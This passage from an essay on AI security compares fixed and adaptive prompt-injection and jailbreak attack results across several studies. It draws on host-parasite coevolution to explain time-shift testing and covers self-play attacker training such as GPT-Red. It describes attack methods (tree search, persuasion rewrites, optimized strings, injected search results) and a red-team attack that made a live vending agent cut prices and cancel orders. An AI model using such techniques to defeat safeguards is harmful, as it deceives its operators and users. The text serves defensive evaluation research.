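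In another set of contests, the attack success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 percent when the defending model could remember the attacker's earlier attempts. Real attackers can often keep a model from remembering those attempts by opening a new conversation.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) isolated a different factor, whether the attacker optimizes against the defense or only against the model. They tested eight defenses on agents built from Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, two small and now old models, and gave the attackers white-box access to everything. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. But most of these attacks add an optimized string to a plain injection, and the string would strengthen the injection even without a defense. On Llama3-8B, plain injections worked only 9 percent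 of the time against the undefended agent.

For two of the defenses, Zhan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They optimized one set of strings against the undefended agent and another to account for the defense, then tried both on the defended agent. With a perplexity filter on Vicuna-7B, the first set succeeded 24 percent of the time and the second 76 percent. With a defense that paraphrases incoming text on Llama3-8B, the figures were 8 and 54 percent. Testers often use only the first kind of string. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's models, first tests defenses this way and labels the results non-adaptive.

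The study by He and colleagues shows a smaller gap. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each of seven defenses averaged 21.7 percent with prewritten injections and 41.8 percent with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

The adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable, which inflates the gap. As a rough measure of this inflation, the undefended model's worst case rose about 11 points, from 46.2 percent with prewritten injections to 57.5 percent with adaptive ones. So perhaps half of the 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B would have appeared without any defense, because the attacks were stronger and the cases easier.

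The same study shows how much an adaptive score depends on the attacker. The strongest of the six adaptive attacks against all seven defenses was a search modeled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, with 200 runs of the agent per case. Its success rate against MetaSecAlign was 25 percent, compared with 96 percent in the original study. The query budget is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the original search was allowed 800 queries but its median success against MetaSecAlign took only 37. The underlying models and the cases were different, and the skill of the model that writes the attacks may matter as well.

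### When refusing more looks like robustness

The studies so far mostly concern prompt injection in agents. For jailbreaks of recent models, the best comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study that found old disguises to be almost useless. It tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

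The strongest attack was a tree search, in which a language model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest for up to three steps. It succeeded on 8.52 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.02 percent against Fable 5 and 8.75 percent against Fable 5.1. The old disguises succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1.

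These rates have different denominators. Each request went through six disguises, so the 0.17 percent is a share of 46,956 attempts, while the 8.52 percent is a share of 7,826 requests. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they broke at most about 1.0 percent of requests, even if each success was on a different request. The tree search therefore broke at least eight times as many requests as the disguises did, although the raw percentages differ by a factor of fifty.

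Feedback wasn't always necessary either. Franco used a persuasion attack that rewrites each request once, without using the model's reply. It succeeded on 3.00 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.42 percent against Fable 5, and 7.63 percent against Fable 5.1, where it did nearly as well as the tree search. A fixed set of well-written persuasive requests would therefore have revealed most of the weakness that the search found in Fable 5.1, though a fixed set of old disguises probably would not have.

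By these scores, Fable 5 resists the tree search best. But it also returned nothing at all far more often than the other two. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the score is a product of two quantities:

attack success rate = share of attempts answered × share of answers that are harmful

For the tree search, Franco's figures imply roughly the following:

- Opus 4.8: 84 percent answered × 10.1 percent harmful = 8.5 percent
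- Fable 5: 52 percent answered × 9.7 percent harmful = 5.0 percent
- Fable 5.1: 72 percent answered × 12.1 percent harmful = 8.8 percent

When Fable 5 answered, it gave harmful help almost as often as Opus 4.8 did, so most of its lead came from not answering. A developer could get the same improvement by blocking 40 percent of all requests at random, which would lower the attack success rate by 40 percent but make the model much less useful. Franco's test has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 leaves harmful requests unanswered more often than harmless ones.

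Giving no answer still stops that particular attempt, so it shouldn't be dismissed. The share of answers that are harmful is also hard to compare across the three models, because they answered different sets of requests. If Fable 5 didn't answer the most dangerous ones, the requests it did answer aren't comparable with those that Opus 4.8 answered.

Refusals don't explain the differences under the persuasion attack. Among answered attempts, the share of harmful replies was 3.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 0.7 percent for Fable 5 and 9.5 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 does seem to resist persuasion better. It is uncertain how much worse Fable 5.1 is, because Franco attacked it with a newer attacker model than the one used on the other two.

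### Defenses that withstood adaptive attack

The 12 broken defenses don't show that every defense breaks. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan an agent's actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injection is guaranteed to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks.

Progent, a related defense, has been tested against adaptive attacks twice. It checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, rather than trying to recognize injections. Narisetty and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent with the stock injections, and the rate was 2.6 percent with an attack written to beat it. They call this a single small data point because they used one handwritten attack and no automated optimization.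 Ma and colleagues did use an automated search, and it didn't raise the attack success rate against Progent much on GPT-4o-mini either.

In the 500-round campaigns described in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a filter on the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. This result doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because a developer protecting a particular secret knows what to look for in the output, but harmful help can take countless forms.

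He et al. also tested their own defense, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. None of their six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5 percent of the time. Many of the defenses that Nasr et al. broke had also done extremely well in their designers' own tests, so RETA needs independent testing.

### The results side by side

The table can be used to compare the two scores within a row but not to rank the defenses, because the goals, models, judges and budgets differ from study to study. Even within their own study, Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense the way its designers had, and they say they aimed to show that current tests mislead, not to compare defenses.

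| Study | Defense and model | What the attacker had | Attack budget | Fixed score | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | No added defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agent's output | 800 queries per case | 30% | 100% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agent's output | 800 queries per case | 28% | 99% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, MetaSecAlign 70B | The agent's output | 800 queries per case | 1% | 99% |
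| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign 70B | The agent's output | 800 queries per case | 5% (designers reported 2%) | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output, plus the filter's score and verdict | 800 queries per case | 0% | 71% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MELON, Llama-3.3-70B | Output, plus full knowledge of MELON | 800 queries per case | 23% | 95% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | Number of successes only | A small, fixed number of rounds | 0% | 28% |
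| Zhan and colleagues | Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | White-box access to model and filter | One optimized string per case | 24% (strings optimized without the filter) | 76% |
| He and colleagues | Average of seven defenses, Qwen3-4B | The agent's behavior | 200 agent runs per case for the strongest attack | 21.7% | 41.8% (on 40 vulnerable cases) |
| Jain and colleagues | No added defense, Claude Opus 4.6 | Earlier replies and results | 15 rounds | 0% (first round) | 7.9% |
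| Jain and colleagues | No added defense, GPT-5.4 | Earlier replies and results | 15 rounds | 0% (first round) | 9.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | No added defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Earlier replies and results | 15 rounds | 1.0% (first round) | 16.8% |
| Franco | Safety training, Opus 4.8 | Replies only | Tree search, three steps | 0.17% of attempts | 8.52% of requests |
| Franco | Safety training, Fable 5 | Replies only | Tree search, three steps | 0.04% of attempts | 5.02% of requests |
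| Franco | Safety training, Fable 5.1 | Replies only | Tree search, three steps | Not tested | 8.75% of requests |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge of the defense's design | One handwritten attack | 4.2% | 2.6% |

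## What biology knows about coevolving opponents

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker adapted and the defense stayed fixed. Outside a test, developers respond to attackers, and attackers then respond to the new defense. Biologists call it coevolution when two opponents each change in response to the other. They have studied it for decades in parasites (the attackers) and their hosts (the defenders), and they can test one side against opponents from its past and its future.

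### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used fossil data to argue that the probability of extinction within any group of organisms stays about the same over time, as Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*. This is surprising, because we would expect a group that has had millions of years to adapt to be safer than a new one. Van Valen explained that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are also evolving. When one species improves, conditions get worse for those it competes with, eats or infects, so each has to keep adapting just to hold its position. This idea is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

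*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that the law is controversial and that critics have questioned the fossil evidence. But the explanation for it, that conflict between species can keep evolution going even when the physical environment doesn't change, has been very influential.

Two opponents can both change a great deal while neither gains on the other. Suppose a parasite infects half the hosts it encounters. Many generations later, its descendants can infect 90 percent of the original hosts, but the hosts have become more resistant, so the parasites still infect only half of those alive now. Someone who recorded only current infections would miss this change, while testing each generation of parasites on frozen samples of the original hosts would show steady progress. *Experimental coevolution of species interactions* (Brockhurst and Koskella,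 2013) describes both measurements and explains that they can give different results.

Scoring each new version of a defense on a fixed attack set is like testing each generation of hosts against frozen parasites. The scores can improve every year while current attackers succeed as often as before.

Laboratory experiments confirm that an evolving opponent speeds up evolution. Brockhurst and Koskella describe one with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and Φ2, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). In some populations both could evolve. In others, the researchers kept replacing the bacteria with the original strain, so only the phage evolved. The phage's genome changed twice as fast when the bacteria could evolve too. Separate phage populations also became almost ten times as different from one another, so the same starting point can produce quite different attackers.

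### Arms races and fluctuating selection

In arms race dynamics, both sides accumulate improvements. Newer parasites can infect a wider range of hosts, and newer hosts resist a wider range of parasites. In fluctuating selection, no type stays ahead for long. Parasites adapt to whichever host type is common, which gives rare hosts an advantage until they become common themselves, so types that had nearly disappeared can return.

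The pattern depends partly on the genetics of infection. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard models. In the matching-alleles model, each type of parasite can infect only one type of host. If 80 percent of hosts are type A and 20 percent are type B, a parasite that matches A can infect four times as many hosts as one that matches B, so A-matching parasites multiply. Type A hosts then suffer most of the infections, type B hosts leave more offspring, and in time most hosts are type B. The advantage passes to parasites that match B, and the cycle starts again.

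In the gene-for-gene model, some parasites can infect every host and others only a few, and some hosts resist more parasites than others. If a wider range of infection or resistance doesn't reduce fitness otherwise, the types with the widest range win on both sides, and the result is an arms race. If it does, types with a narrower range can sometimes do better, and fluctuation becomes possible, with both sides escalating for a while and then falling back.

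Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues describe another pattern, which they call a chase. Hosts evolve new traits that the parasite isn't equipped for, and the parasite evolves in response. Because hosts can escape by evolving many different traits, the contest keeps changing, and general strength doesn't decide it. The invention of new families of jailbreaks looks more like a chase than a contest of strength. Real species often mix these patterns. In one experiment with nematode worms and a bacterial parasite, different genes in the same worms followed different patterns.

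### The time-shift test

A time-shift test pits one side against opponents from its past, its present and its future. Biologists carry it out in four steps:

1. They sample both populations at several dates and store the samples, usually in a freezer. Some species leave eggs or spores that survive for decades without help.
2. They revive the samples and grow them under the same conditions, so that time in storage affects the results as little as possible.
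3. They expose hosts from each date to parasites from each date and record the share of hosts infected.
4. They compare the results by time shift, which is the parasite's date minus the host's date.

The made-up numbers below show the percentage of hosts infected in an arms race.

| Arms race | Past hosts | Present hosts | Future hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past parasites | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Present parasites | 70 | 50 | 30 |
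| Future parasites | 90 | 70 | 50 |

Under fluctuating selection, with samples half a cycle apart, the table could look like this:

| Fluctuating selection | Past hosts | Present hosts | Future hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past parasites | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Present parasites | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Future parasites | 70 | 30 | 70 |

In both tables, parasites do equally well against hosts of their own time at all three dates, so you couldn't detect the change or its pattern from current infections alone. The column for present hosts shows both. In the arms race, infection rises from 30 to 50 to 70 percent as the parasites get newer. Under fluctuating selection, it rises from 30 to 70 percent and then falls back to 30. In that second table, past parasites do well against future hosts because a full cycle has passed and the old host types are common again.

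Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, give a simple formula for fluctuating selection with two types on each side. Leaving out a factor for samples that mix several generations, the average share of hosts infected is

W(D) = 1/2 + A · A′ · cos(C − B·D)

D is the time shift, A and A′ measure how far the host and parasite types swing around an even split, B sets the speed of the cycle, and C measures how far the parasites lag behind the hosts. With wide swings and a short lag, samples half a cycle apart produce the values in the 70s and 30s in the table. W is highest when D equals the lag, so the parasites most dangerous to today's hosts come from slightly in the future, when they have had time to catch up.

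The formula also shows that, for small time shifts, newer parasites do better under fluctuating selection, just as they do in an arms race. Gandon and colleagues conclude that only tests over long periods can tell the two patterns apart.

### Water fleas revived from pond mud

The best-known time-shift test in nature used mud from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium. Water fleas of the species *Daphnia magna* live there with *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects them and stops them from reproducing. Both leave dormant stages that become buried in the sediment. For *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores and cut them into layers two centimeters thick. Each layer covered about two to four years, and the oldest was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the buried eggs, recovered parasites from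 the same layers, and exposed the water fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, their own layer and the layer above.

Parasites from the same layer as the water fleas infected 65 percent of them on average, compared with 55 percent for past parasites and 57 percent for future ones. Fluctuating selection can produce this peak in the present, whereas a simple arms race would have made the future parasites the most infective. The parasites had adapted to the hosts of their time and lost some of that advantage within a few years.

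The effect is modest, and the statistics are borderline (P = 0.05 for the two experiments together). Parasites from the same layer did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested, and better than future ones at 11. The effect was clearer in the experiment that used three parasite samples per layer (P = 0.01). The other experiment used only one sample per layer and showed no significant overall effect of time shift. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that differences between individual parasites obscured the effect. An earlier one-year study at another location found no evidence of coevolution.

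Timing also affects how easily such a test finds anything. Gandon and colleagues calculate that parasites from the same date come out on top only if

C/π < D/T < 1 − C/π

where T is the length of a full cycle and D is now the gap between samples. This requires the parasites to be less than a quarter of a cycle behind the hosts. It also requires a suitable gap: samples exactly one cycle apart would have shown no difference between past, present and future.

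Over the whole period, the parasites showed no net change in how often they infected hosts of their own time, as the Red Queen hypothesis would suggest. But newer parasites produced more spores and reduced the water fleas' fertility more, so each infection did more harm. An attack success rate can likewise stay flat while successful attacks become more harmful, if it counts every success equally, whatever the attacker obtained.

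### How the cost of resistance slows an arms race

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* and phage Φ2 behave differently from the water fleas and their parasite, at least at first. In the early experiments that Gandon and colleagues review, researchers grew the two together and regularly moved a small sample into fresh liquid. Phages from two transfers earlier, about 14 bacterial generations, infected fewer bacteria than phages from the same time as the bacteria, while phages from two transfers later infected more. Tests over longer intervals gave the same result, which fits an arms race.

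Hall and colleagues then studied how coevolution changes as it continues in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), combining infection tests with sequencing of a phage gene involved in infection. The study ran for sixty rounds, according to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review of such experiments. The arms race slowed, while fluctuating selection on individual types continued and became more important.

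Another review, *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, gives a good reason to doubt that this happened because both sides had run out of useful mutations. Some populations contained phages that could infect all the bacteria, or bacteria that could resist all the phages, yet average infectivity and resistance leveled off at intermediate values. The strongest types didn't take over, so they probably had disadvantages in other traits.

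It is fairly clear why resistance to phages harms bacteria in other ways. Brockhurst and Koskella explain that phages often attach to surface proteins that the bacterium uses to take up nutrients or to move. A mutation that changes the protein keeps the phage out but tends to make the protein work less well. Resistance to one phage can also make a bacterium more vulnerable to another. Phages face tradeoffs too, since mutants that can infect new hosts often grow less well on their original ones.

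Extra resistance spreads among bacteria only if the benefit of preventing infections outweighs the harm to growth. When resistance slows growth too much, less resistant bacteria start to replace the others. The phages then gain little from being able to infect a wide range of bacteria, and because that ability has drawbacks, they lose some of it. Extra resistance can then become beneficial again.

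Lopez Pascua and colleagues tested this by changing the food supply, since resistance usually harms bacteria less when food is plentiful. They used bacteria and phages that had coevolved for 12 transfers in six well-fed populations and six with a tenth of the nutrients. They took 120 bacterial samples and 120 phage samples from each population, spread over six dates, and tested every pair, for 14,400 tests per population. Five of the six well-fed populations showed an arms race, compared with two of the six poorly fed ones. In three of the poorly fed populations, resistance and infectivity rose and fell without a trend. Bacteria that resisted many phages and phages that infected many bacteria evolved there too, but types with narrower ranges often replaced them.

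Food also affects how many bacteria there are and how often they meet phages, so fitness costs weren't the only thing that changed. Lopez Pascua and colleagues separated the two effects in a mathematical model. Either lower costs or larger populations alone could turn cycles into an arms race. At very high costs, the bacteria stayed at their lowest level of resistance and the phages at their lowest level of infectivity.

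Coevolution doesn't guarantee that every defense will fall. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes in microbial communities* describes early experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* in which coevolution stopped after at most one and a half cycles of resistance and counterattack. The bacteria changed the surface molecules that the phages attached to, and the phages couldn't evolve a way around the change. A defense that removes what attackers need to get in may last much longer than one that recognizes known attackers.

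### What a test against past opponents would find

Testing a new defense only on old attacks amounts to filling in only the time-shift table's cell for present hosts and past parasites. In both toy tables, past parasites infect 30 percent of present hosts. Present parasites infect 50 percent in the arms race and 70 percent under fluctuating selection, so the test would overstate the defense in both cases.

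The error would grow over time in an arms race. If the hosts stopped changing, as a defense does when its developer stops updating it, future parasites would infect 70 percent of them. Testing with older attacks would raise the defense's score further and make that score a less accurate forecast of how it will perform. A failure against older attacks would still be a reliable result, since newer parasites can infect any host that older ones could.

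Under fluctuating selection, the effect of the opponents' age is less predictable. Future parasites would infect 30 percent of unchanged present hosts, so the old test would forecast that figure correctly by luck. Parasites from a full cycle ago would infect 70 percent, as many as current ones do. A tester who discards the oldest attacks as obsolete might therefore discard ones that are about to work again. The error is smaller for the water fleas, where a test with parasites from the layer below would have put the infection rate at 55 percent when it was really 65.

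The two sides can follow different patterns. Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2021), in *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, collected bacteria and phages from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees in Oxfordshire over four years. They tested 3,072 bacterial samples against phages from the same tree in each of the four years. Bacteria from the last two years tended to resist past phages better than later ones, as in an arms race. Phages from the same two years did worse against bacteria from the distant past than against bacteria from their own time, as under fluctuating selection. Some old phages may have weakened in storage, which would make bacteria look more resistant to past phages than they were. But the researchers had seen the same asymmetry within a single season, when they could rule this out.

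A jailbreak defense's record against old attacks doesn't measure how attackers' abilities are changing, so testers need to vary the date of the attacks and the date of the defense separately.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Parasites depend on chance mutations for new attacks, and this can hold them back for a long time. Brockhurst and Koskella describe a phage that evolved a way into *E. coli* through a different surface protein. This took four mutations, acquired step by step, and was possible only after particular resistant bacteria had evolved. A human attacker who knows how a defense works can plan several steps ahead and skip those that are useless on their own. We therefore can't use the speed of evolution in a pond or a flask to estimate how quickly a jailbreak defense will fail.

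Human attackers can also share methods immediately. A useful mutation spreads only as its carriers multiply and move, whereas anyone can use a jailbreak the day somebody posts it online. It may not work on every model, though, as the replays by Jain and colleagues showed.

The analogy is weakest on forgetting. Parasites that adapt to new hosts often lose the ability to infect old ones, which helps produce fluctuating selection. People can keep their old attacks when they learn new ones, because they can save them in a file. In the toy table for fluctuating selection, present parasites infect 30, 70 and 30 percent of past, present and future hosts. If they also had all the abilities of past parasites, they would infect at least 70 percent of all three. An old jailbreak can work again as soon as a developer drops the protection against it, without another cycle of selection.

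Developers can also store every known attack and run them all before each release, which water fleas cannot do. These tests would reveal a loss of protection but would not prevent it. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose blood, 14 years after the illness began, contained antibodies against the virus strain from the previous year but none that worked against the original strain. A model retrained against new attacks could similarly lose its resistance to old ones.

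The trade-off between resistance and other functions carries over fairly well to jailbreak defenses, since filters such as PIGuard also block useful work. But natural selection automatically removes resistance that impairs an organism too much, while a developer decides how much usefulness to give up and can reserve the strictest filters for the most dangerous subjects. Attackers often lose very little when a prompt fails, perhaps only a few seconds. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues expect endless coevolution mainly where both sides are under about equally strong pressure, which may not be true of jailbreaks.

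Fluctuating selection also needs a varied host population, in which rare types can escape attack. Millions of people use the same few chatbots, so attackers have good reason to study those. An obscure defense, like a rare host type, may hold up for a while because hardly anyone has tried to break it. In that case, its record would be a poor guide to how well it would work in a popular product.

Biologists can prevent one side from evolving and see what difference this makes, as they did with phage Φ2. A released chatbot has no such control group, so a change in attacks after a new defense could have causes other than that defense. But the time-shift test requires only dated samples of both sides, so a developer who keeps old attacks and old versions of a model could fill in the same table for jailbreaks.

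## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Time-shift tests are easier to run on computer programs than on water fleas, because a saved program doesn't weaken in storage. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained opposing programs against each other, a method known as competitive coevolution or self-play. In a typical experiment, simulated predators chase simulated prey. The best predators and the best prey of each generation produce slightly altered offspring, so each side keeps facing a changed opponent. Language model developers now train attackers and defenders in a similar way. They hope the defense will also hold against attackers it never trained with, but the early experiments give reasons to doubt this.

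### Progress that success rates hide

A predator's score depends on the prey it meets. Its success rate can stay flat while both sides improve, as with hosts and parasites, or rise because the prey have become worse. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed saving the best individual from each generation and testing current individuals against all the earlier opponents. Nolfi and Floreano extended this in 1998 by testing every generation against every generation of opponents, past and future. For 500 generations, that takes 250,000 pairings. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon sampled roughly every tenth generation instead, which cut the work by a factor of 100 and still showed the long-term trends.

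*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress: local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. Nobody can test against all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress using opponents from separate experiments.

Improving against the current opponent often doesn't lead to improvement against opponents in general. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and most ended in a cycle in which both sides kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Cycles are possible because strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training also doesn't reward skills that the current opponent never tests, so a program can lose them, and then an old strategy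 works again.

Learning can also stop altogether if one side becomes too strong. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a common training rule that shows why. The attacker writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The rule then gives attack i a weight of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + η)

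where r̄ is the average reward of the 16, σ is their standard deviation, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one attack succeeds, it gets a weight of nearly 4 and each failure gets about −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would learn nothing from about 85 percent of its groups of 16. The weights are also zero if all 16 succeed, so an attacker that always wins stops learning too.

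### Keeping past opponents

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a remedy for forgetting that they called a hall of fame. After each generation, the experimenter saves a copy of the best individual. New individuals then face opponents drawn at random from all the saved copies, so they can't score well by beating only the latest ones.

Training against a hall of fame, an archive of past opponents, can produce historical progress but doesn't guarantee global progress. Miconi and Channon recount an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. With it, newer individuals were much better at beating their ancestors' opponents. But in some circumstances, they lost to individuals that had evolved without it. They had become good at beating the opponents in their own archive, which were only a small sample of the possible ones.

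*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares four methods on a predator and prey task. All four produced global progress in the long run, though at different rates and with different amounts of backsliding. The Generalist method, which doesn't use an archive, did best. It trains individuals against ten opponents for 20 generations, then tests them against all 80 in the population. New versions replace old ones only if they do better in this wider test, which includes opponents held out of training.

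### GPT-Red and prompt injection

In July 2026 OpenAI described the largest documented safety training run for a language model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The company trained an attacker model with about as much computing power as it had recently used for the reinforcement learning of its production models.

In each round, a defender model carries out an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker gets a goal, such as leaking an access key, and may alter only material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result. It can try drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final attack. Attacks that break the rules, which are checked automatically, earn zero reward. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and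 finishes the user's task. A defender that ignored everything it read would resist every injection but fail many of its tasks.

The attacker trains against multiple defenders. In preliminary runs with only one, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against defenders with different strengths rewards the attacker for finding each one's weakness. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders that were no longer being trained, attacks that beat one didn't always beat the other eight. GPT-Red's opponents also included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

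In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen one, a frozen one that could try drafts on the defender, and one that kept learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests. Even the frozen attackers wrote new attacks, so they were a harder baseline to beat than a fixed attack set would have been.

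These tests used what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to extract a secret PIN. The user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but is trying to break an instruction rather than get harmful help.

In a time-shift test from the same experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender, which suggests an arms race without much forgetting. But all the defenders came from the same run, so this is evidence of progress against past opponents (historical progress), not against defenders in general (global progress). Attackers trained against a fixed defender mainly learned to beat that defender and did worse against others.

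Wallace and colleagues compared model-written attacks with human ones, using scenarios from a public competition on indirect injection, where the attack sits in material an agent reads. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the humans. However, the competition supplied the scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

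GPT-Red also worked outside the training setup. It received a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three attack goals against the real system, including cutting a product's price to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 still fell for

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. How well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks depended heavily on the test. None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked on it. When GPT-Red attacked it in the same scenarios with access to the model, the attacks succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. But on the hardest held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 failed between 11 and almost 50 percent of the time. Some of these failures may be scoring errors, and the live test left out the other protections in OpenAI's products.

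OpenAI sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks for testing. The resulting fixed attack set is much harder than one made of old human attacks, and it revealed weaknesses that none of the competition's attacks did.

The live test used a new scenario, but GPT-Red was attacking a model that had trained on GPT-Red's own attacks. The human attacks came from people GPT-5.6 hadn't trained against, but those people couldn't revise their attacks after seeing how it responded. Neither test shows how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker who adapts to it.

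GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent of direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI made many other changes between the two models, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also trained the attacker that produced these attacks.

These GPT-5.6 results all concern direct or indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues list jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that use images among the areas where it needs more training.

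### Jailbreak attackers that repeat themselves

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to jailbreaks with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender responds. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

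In theory, the method guarantees a safe reply to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose a reward model scores each reply from −1 to 1, with harmful replies below 0 and plain refusals at 0. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least 0. If any prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

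"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, which can make mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Training may appear to have settled when a better attack exists but the attacker has not found it.

In experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam found attacks that were 17.8 percent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker drifted toward a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from different requests. Self-RedTeam also reduced attack success rates by up to 95 percent on models that had already been trained for safety. Its defenders did better across 14 safety benchmarks than defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks.

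Tava's jailbreak experiment, from November 2026, suggests that a learning defender may only delay the loss of diversity. It trained a Qwen attacker with 14 billion parameters against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in three arms. In the co-trained arm, the defender updated after every second attacker update. The half-step arm was the same, except that the attacker learned at half the rate. In the frozen-defender arm, only the attacker learned.

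Tava measured diversity by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between attacks on the same request. The diversity score is that average divided by its value before training, so a score of 1 means no diversity was lost. The success rates below are the shares of attacks that beat the original, untrained defender.

| | Co-trained | Half-step | Frozen defender |
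|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.995 | 0.496 |
| Diversity after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.705 | 0.519 |
| Success rate after 12 attacker updates | 50.0% | 16.3% | 61.1% |
| Success rate after 24 attacker updates | 83.7% | 53.4% | 67.3% |

After 12 updates, the attacker facing a learning defender had kept far more of its diversity, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues. After 24 updates, that advantage had almost disappeared, and 83 to 88 percent of the co-trained attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. The half-step attacker stayed more diverse, but partly because it had learned less. At points in training where 40 to 50 percent of attacks succeeded, its diversity averaged 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the co-trained attacker.

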